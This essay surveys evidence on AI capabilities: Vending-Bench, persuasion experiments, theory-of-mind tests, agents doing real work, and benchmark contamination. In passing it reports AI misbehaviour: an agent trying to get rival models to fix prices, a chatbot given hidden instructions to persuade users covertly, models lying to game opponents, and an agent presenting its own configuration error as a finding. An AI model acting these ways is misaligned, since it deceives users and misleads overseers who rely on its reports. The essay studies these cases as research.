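False beliefs caused many of the failures in Vending-Bench, a simulation that Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each step is simple, but a run lasts months of simulated time.

The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. In its worst run it sold nothing. One typical failure began when an agent assumed an order had arrived because the delivery date had passed. It could not stock the machine, decided the business had failed, and tried to close it. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when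 the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

Models have since become much steadier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year in the second version of the test. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, so a model can perform steadily and still be a mediocre manager.

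AI has improved similarly at long video games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, like Claude Fable 5, has finished Pokémon FireRed, a game that takes most people dozens of hours. It also completed a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. But the same model scored 7.8% on the much shorter games in ARC-AGI-3. The standard setup's poor memory explains part of the difference. Familiarity may explain some of the rest, since there are many Pokémon walkthroughs online and Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel. Frontier models have had no such advantage in Earthborne Rangers, the obscure board game that Epoch AI uses, but they still beat the median human player on average.

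These games show that current models can pursue a goal through thousands of actions. But each game has a fixed goal, and its world changes only in ways its designers programmed.

### Goals, delays and opponents

ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities that its games test, but the player only has to discover a goal that a designer has already chosen. Governments and companies have to decide which goals are worth pursuing and make trade-offs between them. Current models can struggle even to work out what someone else wants. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the model with the perfect ARC-AGI-3 score solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user asked for. A game rewards an agent for finding the single condition that ends the level, whereas a person's request usually leaves much of the aim unstated.

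ARC Prize itself does not treat the result as proof of AGI. It points out that its games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by Astra's symbolic models of the games. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key question is how robust that ability is, and he expected many problems in open-ended real tasks. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

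Feedback is also much slower in real planning. Half of the human attempts at ARC-AGI-3 games lasted less than seven and a half minutes, and the player saw the effect of every action. A government's plan can take years to show results, and even then it is unclear how much the plan contributed, because fuel prices or an election may have mattered more and nobody can rerun those years with a different plan. A benchmark could simulate such delays, but the agent would be learning about the simulator, which may not accurately model the things that make long plans fail.

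These tests also don't include opponents as capable as those that a government or a large company faces. In one version of Vending-Bench, several AI agents run competing vending machines in a small simulated market, and Opus 4.6 tried to get its rivals, which were other language models, to fix prices. Computers beat the best human players at chess and Go years ago, but both games have fixed rules and each player can see the whole board. A rival company hides its intentions, studies its competitor's habits and may persuade a regulator to change the rules, so a plan that would work if no one opposed it can fail because someone has noticed it.

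## Social intelligence: persuasion, understanding others and negotiation

Social intelligence is the ability to understand people and influence what they do. A company relies on it to persuade a regulator to change the rules. A system that was superintelligent in this domain would understand, persuade, negotiate with and organise people better than the most capable leaders and their teams. It could do this with one person or with millions, and keep their cooperation for years. A mediator in a civil war, for example, may spend years in private meetings with people who distrust one another, and then has to keep them to the agreement after they sign it.

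Most of the evidence concerns a much smaller task, which is changing a stranger's mind in one written conversation.

### A contest with debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well frontier models and skilled people persuade others in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. Software assigned a human or an AI persuader at random, and participants did not learn which they had. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change in a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

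| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |

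The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points on average. Four of the human debaters were world champions, and as a group the debaters picked the policies they expected to argue best. They did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

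The fourth experiment involved real money. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, or 3.2 times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain. However, giving away part of £1 is a small decision compared with changing one's vote or signing up for a monthly donation.

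### Winning by volume

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and shortened its messages to the length of theirs, its lead over the best human group disappeared.

That group was 43 of the debaters, who had returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, they moved opinions by 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

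Longer messages hold more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Across all the groups in the first two experiments, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. In practice, few people can inspect 37 claims in 14 minutes.

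In Bostrom's terms, this is mostly an advantage of speed, not quality. At a human pace, the AI was as good as some of the world's best debaters but no better. Speed counts towards superintelligence too, and it may be enough to win in writing. But the format suited the AI. Debaters and canvassers mostly persuade by talking, and here they had to type every message from scratch because the researchers had disabled pasting. Each also worked alone, whereas a political campaign has pollsters, writers and local volunteers.

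The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

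Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a policy and were paid to do so. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built an assistant with web search and a voice mode, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks.

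After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end, each user in one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

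The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the one open conversation moved it 21 points. The 1-point figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but there was a small detectable effect on a scale that combined three questions: 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

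One reason for the tenfold difference is that the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it touches on everyday matters such as jobs and money, and they later added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The chatbot still raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the covert group never saw it mentioned. The hidden instructions increased the share of people who received at least one relevant argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about:

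0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Rarity therefore explains about a factor of two, and the remaining factor of five has other causes. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation where it came up, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of their effect had probably also faded by the final survey, whereas the open conversation's effect was measured immediately.

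Even these brief remarks made users in the covert group slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would risk losing more users.

### Skill and opportunity

The two experiments fit together well. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI is once it has someone's attention, and Velez and colleagues measured how often it gets that attention in ordinary use. A rough formula for the effect on a whole population combines the two:

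average shift = share of people reached × shift per conversation

If a campaign got 5% of voters to spend 14 minutes with the AI, and each shifted by 13 points, average opinion would move by 0.65 points. If the effect on those voters then faded to 1.9 points, the average shift would fall to about 0.1 points. Few people start such conversations themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections.

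In survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Reach may help explain the difference. An advertisement may change fewer minds per viewer, but a campaign can show it to people who never asked to discuss politics.

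The covert experiment doesn't show how much a more capable system could achieve, because the researchers chose the chatbot's strategy and told it to be restrained. A skilled political organiser would decide whom to approach, work through people's friends and employers, and wait for an event that made the subject urgent. Nobody has tested whether AI can plan such a campaign, and this planning is a large part of the skill superintelligence would require.

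### False-belief tests

Choosing whom to approach and what argument to use takes theory of mind, a sense of what other people believe and want. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. Asked where John will look for the cat, a child who understands that he missed the move will say the basket, and one who doesn't will say the box.

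The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave this story to GPT-3.5, which put the probability of the basket at 98%. Kosinski judged that the best models did about as well on such tests as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023) then changed small details of the stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In another of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate, and GPT-3.5 got this right. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam would believe it held chocolate. It gave 98% when the story stated that Sam could not read.

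To prevent models from relying on memorised answers, Kosinski later tested them on 40 new stories written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

Models have improved a good deal since then. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) attributes this mainly to general gains in capability and partly to reasoning before answering, which helps models cope with altered stories. However, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes frontier models' performance on these tests as brittle.

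*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) offers some evidence about how models solve the stories, mainly from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. It identifies components that detect a mismatch between the world and any representation of it, such as a belief or an outdated photograph. The model may therefore need no special machinery for reasoning about minds to get the right answer, though the paper leaves open whether it has some as well. A mismatch detector would help with John and the cat, but would be much less useful for working out why a colleague has stopped replying to emails.

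### Acting on what someone believes

A model can correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to use that to predict what they will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested small open models on what a character in a story knew and then on what the character would do. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge correctly but only 28.9% of those about actions, where random guessing between the two options would give 50%. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%, so it had much of the information it needed but did not apply it unprompted.

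Stronger models have largely closed this gap in simple games. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models in a text game where characters walk in and out of a room while others move objects between containers. At the end of a turn, one character has to name what is in a container. The player loses half a point for telling a character something or asking for information, and nothing for passing. So the player should tell a teammate who is about to answer what is in the container only if that teammate missed the last move.

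When models had to choose immediately, those from before mid-2025 did no better than guessing. Newer ones reached human level at tracking what others knew, but still failed to identify when they themselves lacked information. When they could reason first, the best models were nearly perfect at both tasks, and some also lied to opponents when lying gave them an advantage. The human comparison is weak because Ackerman had only ten participants, recruited through online channels about AI alignment.

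*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could create beliefs in other characters. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't, by moving people and objects so that Liam sees only part of what happens. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of cases and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants. Its success rate varied more than theirs between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, even though the underlying puzzles were the same.

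### Finding out what the other side wants

In these games, a model can work out what the other characters know from who was in the room when something happened. Negotiators usually have to discover what the other side knows and wants by talking to them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game between two parties who prefer different proposals.

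Three proposals, A, B and C, each affect three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the other party, the target, to choose A. The target knows only five of the effects and initially prefers C. Two particular facts will make the target switch to A, but a target that learns everything will choose B. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and values, and reveal only the right facts.

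Moore and colleagues compared people with OpenAI's o3, sometimes showing the persuader the target's knowledge and preferences and sometimes hiding them. The figures are success rates:

| Target | Target's mind | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strictly rational program | hidden | 6% | 29% |
| A strictly rational program | shown | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | hidden | 51% | 34% |
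| People with assigned preferences | shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own preferences | shown | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did very well if it could see what the target wanted, but no better than chance if it had to ask. In the hidden condition it asked fewer questions than people did, 4.7 per game against 6.1, and revealed about twice as many facts. Against human targets, this approach worked at least as well as the human persuaders' did. (With hidden preferences, o3's leads over people were too small to be statistically significant, and the 94% comes from only 18 games.)

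Human targets made the game easier. They often volunteered what they wanted, and they could choose an option that suited both sides, whereas the program stuck with its first choice in a tie. They also tolerated a lot of information, as the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did. So a model can persuade people very well without finding out much about them. That would be a serious weakness against a professional negotiator, who volunteers nothing and notices what the other side fails to ask.

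o3 dates from April 2025, and Ackerman's results suggest that newer models would do better. The game is also simpler than a real negotiation. Neither side makes offers or concessions, the program always answers truthfully, and nobody can walk away to get a better deal elsewhere.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested how well models predict an opponent who is also trying to predict them. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The opponent was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 human players. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round. When it was instructed to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it averaged 27.8, which was also level with people.

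In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than the human participants. The people had only three or four seconds for each choice, though, while GPT-5 could reason before it answered. The two games show that a model can follow an opponent's strategy through many rounds, but the players had only two or three possible moves and could not talk to each other.

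### Trust, leadership and meeting in person

Velez and colleagues' experiment lasted 12 weeks, which is long for research of this kind. Over the first four weeks, users' average trust in the chatbot rose only slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. They never had to rely on it for anything as important as a business partnership, where people learn over years whether the other side keeps its promises even when that is expensive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' research, the persuaders were strangers to the participants, so an AI that beats an unknown debater might still lose to a friend or the family doctor.

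It is also unclear how AI would compare with people in face-to-face conversation. At a typical speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, one of the AI's 294-word replies would take two minutes to say, and most listeners would interrupt. The advantage that won the written contest would probably shrink, while a human persuader could use tone, facial expressions and personal standing. But Hackenburg and colleagues point to recent studies in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text, so these human advantages may help less than expected.

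Leadership is the largest gap in the evidence. AI agents have coordinated more than a thousand copies of a model to build a prototype operating system, but leading people is different because they can resent a colleague's promotion or leave for a competitor. To compare AI with good human leaders, researchers would have to randomly assign similar organisations to each and track their results and staff turnover for several years, by which time the model would be several generations out of date.

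## Real work: top-scoring models in ordinary jobs

Most jobs need several of the abilities in the earlier sections at once. A tax adviser, for example, reads documents, does calculations, plans around deadlines and works out what a client is worried about. A superintelligent system would have to do such jobs better than whole firms of specialists. So far, researchers have tested whether a model's work is good enough for an employer to accept from one person, which is a much lower standard.

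### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score so far, 174, on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI's combined scale for many benchmarks (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In November 2026, Hong gave the index's two top-scoring models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

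*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of the same trial. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model had a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

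Epoch AI graded the models' work against a list of requirements that it also applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, they suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This second mistake was worse than the first, because it would have misled anyone who trusted the report.

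In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a graph with too much information. A staff designer made a clean, simple chart for the same task. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

### How much 11 tasks can show

Eleven tasks with one attempt each are a small sample. A model that fails all of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 24% on similar work, since a model with that rate would fail 11 times in a row about once in twenty trials:

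0.76^11 ≈ 0.05

The 65% average is also imprecise. If scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, which is only a guess, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way. The trial therefore can't distinguish between models with similar scores. But its results make it very unlikely that any of the models could do most of this work acceptably without help, at least at Epoch AI.

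The choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the pass rate will stay near zero however much work AI takes over.

The trial grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own work to AI in February 2026. gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026) describes three tasks that each took Ho 30 to 60 minutes. AI failed all three, though Ho expected it to succeed by the end of the decade.

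METR's figures would have led us to expect a better result. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month, had an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 70 minutes. A model with that chance on each task would fail three in a row less than 1% of the time. Ho's work must have been harder for AI than METR's tasks of the same length, or Ho must have judged the results more strictly.

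### Task lengths inside AI companies

AI companies can study this difference with far more data, because their own researchers delegate work to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November subtitled *The jagged frontier*, measures how often the agents succeed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Human time for the task | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
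|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI explained its method in an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). The tasks are real requests from its research staff. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Each task's length is an estimate of how long a person would need.

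In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In October, agents finished 35% of these tasks alone. If the September pattern still held, they succeeded at more than 70% when tasks completed with human help are included.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). An average over all tasks of the same length hides this difference.

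OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so OpenAI's claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks.

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. Claude provided some of the ratings behind the 26% figure, so the measure is less independent than one based only on human judges.

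*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

### Why benchmark horizons are so much longer

Naam predicted models' METR time horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with the internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the predicted horizons for the matching models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's prediction for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

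The success rates in the table roughly agree with the OpenAI figure. Fitting METR's curve to the October rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

The 26.7-hour figure is harder to defend. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times as long as its 80% horizon. If the best models of late 2026 have a 50% horizon of a 40-hour working week and the ratio is still about ten, their 80% horizon is around 4 hours, which would be 20 times OpenAI's internal figure instead of 133 times.

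The two kinds of horizon also measure different things. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's horizon, which is based on how long tasks took experts who were new to them. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, its estimate for the same job would be much shorter, perhaps a quarter as long.

Real requests can also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. A researcher may ask for a fix that cannot work, or describe the wrong problem. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the agents' 80% horizon on the rest would be about 33 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 77 minutes. An agent that needs one correction from the user also counts as failing to finish alone, even if it delivers what the user wanted.

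A factor of four for familiarity and a factor of two for impossible requests would together reduce a 20-fold gap to 2.5-fold. Both factors are guesses, but they show that Naam's ratio could be right even if METR's measurements are off by much less than a factor of 33.

Naam also argues that the internal horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The slower growth is hard to interpret because the tasks changed. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work, which hides some of the progress. Researchers also learn which jobs suit an agent, which makes progress look faster. The internal figures are still the better guide for a manager deciding how much work to delegate, since a manager's requests will often be vague and depend on unwritten background.

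### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two tests of professional work outside AI research give very different impressions of how close models are to replacing people. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including law and nursing. A model receives one request, with any files it needs, and produces a document, spreadsheet or similar piece of work. Experts then compare the result with a professional's version without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons.

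The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in 23 fields. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and succeeds only if a client would accept the finished project. The best agent tested in 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' post, 45.6% of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed deliverables.

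GPT-5 came out four months before GPT-5.2, so progress between models probably explains little of the difference. The projects are longer, averaging about 29 hours of human work compared with about seven for a GDPval task. Many also involve video, 3D design or architecture, where models' weak spatial reasoning matters more than in a written report.

The scoring matters too. In GDPval, a model can win with flawed work if the professional's version is worse. A freelance project fails if the client can't use it, even if most of it is good. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each with probability 0.65, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all ten is:

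0.65^10 ≈ 0.013

If each project had ten independent requirements, a model that met 65% of requirements would complete only about 1% of projects. At 95%, it would complete about 60%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model can meet most requirements and still complete almost no projects acceptably. The completion rate could also rise quickly once models meet nearly all the requirements. Today's frontier models are much stronger than those of 2025, so they would probably complete more than 2.5% of projects.

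Results from more recent tests are also mixed. Agents completed only about one in four real-world work tasks in July on a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) had models carry out 40 whole projects. The most recent models did well on structured tasks, but results varied considerably between models.

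Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that GDPval chooses its fields by their share of the economy, even though AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in November but did badly at software engineering. GDPx's selection makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but GDPval's broader one is better for judging ordinary jobs, which superintelligence would also have to cover.

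### Whether AI makes developers faster

A model that often fails can still save its users time. But in a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. People still cite this result, though the trial tested models from early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that newer models appear to speed developers up meaningfully, although the group's follow-up trial was too unreliable to show by how much.

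A simple calculation shows how both results are possible. Suppose a task takes t hours by hand, an agent succeeds with probability p, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes c hours. If the developer has to start again after a failure, the average time saved is:

p · t − c

If the agent succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks, it saves time on average as long as briefing it and checking its work take less than about 83 minutes per task. If they take 20 minutes, it saves about an hour on average. Early models succeeded less often, and experienced developers already worked quickly in their own projects, so checking could easily take more time than the model saved.

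In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI. Median use in October was worth $2,400 per researcher per day at OpenAI's list prices. These figures show how much the researchers value help from agents, but not that agents could do the researchers' jobs on their own.

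### Why capable models fail at office work

The models may have failed because they lacked background information. Epoch AI gave them what a new employee would get, but a new employee can also ask a colleague and learn from the first rejection. The models had one attempt and no help. A fairer comparison would give a competent newcomer the same files and one unaided attempt, and some newcomers would fail too. But Fable 5.1 already had many examples of good charts when it made its cluttered one, so more files would probably not have helped.

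Vague goals seem to account for more of the failures. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on tax work with incomplete instructions and conflicting records, using 50 simulated cases and 1,789 files. In one case, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly found that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through. She hadn't asked, but a good adviser would have warned her. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, but the omission is easy to check.

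Employers also apply stricter standards than most benchmarks do. METR reported in March 2026 that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, are not good enough to merge into the project. A model can therefore score well and still produce work that needs revision.

Better preparation could fix some of the faults. A company that planned to use an agent every day would rewrite the agent's instructions after the first bad result and add a check for common mistakes. People who work closely with the newest models are often more impressed than Epoch AI was. Latent Space, whose staff used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks before its release, called it a fully capable AI engineer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, so simple trouble with software is becoming a less convincing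 explanation for failures at office work.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick notes that this definition excludes most jobs, where such tasks are only part of the work. Even among the tasks it covers, he finds areas where AI falls well behind people, though simple errors and hallucinations are no longer the main reason.

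Some failures can only be a lack of skill. GPT-6 Astra had set the output limit in Epoch AI's pilot experiment itself, so it had all the information it needed to see why 22% of the runs came back empty. A careful researcher would have suspected the settings before drawing a conclusion about the models. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' research judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

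## Why benchmark scores can overstate competence

None of the models in Epoch AI's trial met Epoch's standard for staff, even though two of them led its combined benchmark index. Benchmark scores can overstate a model's competence for several reasons. Coding tests give the best evidence of how much each one inflates scores, because outsiders can inspect the code and rerun the tests.

### Questions the model has already seen

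Contamination raises a score by an amount that is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and can solve a share s of the rest by skill. Its score is:

score = m + (1 − m) · s

If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark's questions and can solve 50% of the rest, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%, which is 15 points above its true skill. A model with a true skill of 90% would gain only three points from the same memorised answers, so contamination also makes weak models look closer to strong ones.

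The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes a code change. The change has to pass hidden tests, including some that the old code failed and others that check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and AI developers soon reported scores on it with most new models.

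OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in February 2026 and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the bugs models are asked to fix are public, as are the fixes, and that many developers train models on public code. For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number to recite the fix with its line numbers.

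OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorization added, but one of its findings suggests the scale. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible because their hidden tests required details missing from the task descriptions. One task needed a parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the developers of the software, Django, had added it around version 4.1. If the model solved all 31 tasks from memory, it gained 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

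### Faulty tasks and altered questions

OpenAI audited 138 benchmark tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% had serious faults that made them almost impossible to solve. The most common fault was a test that demanded one particular solution, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. Even if every task outside the audit is sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5 to 10%.

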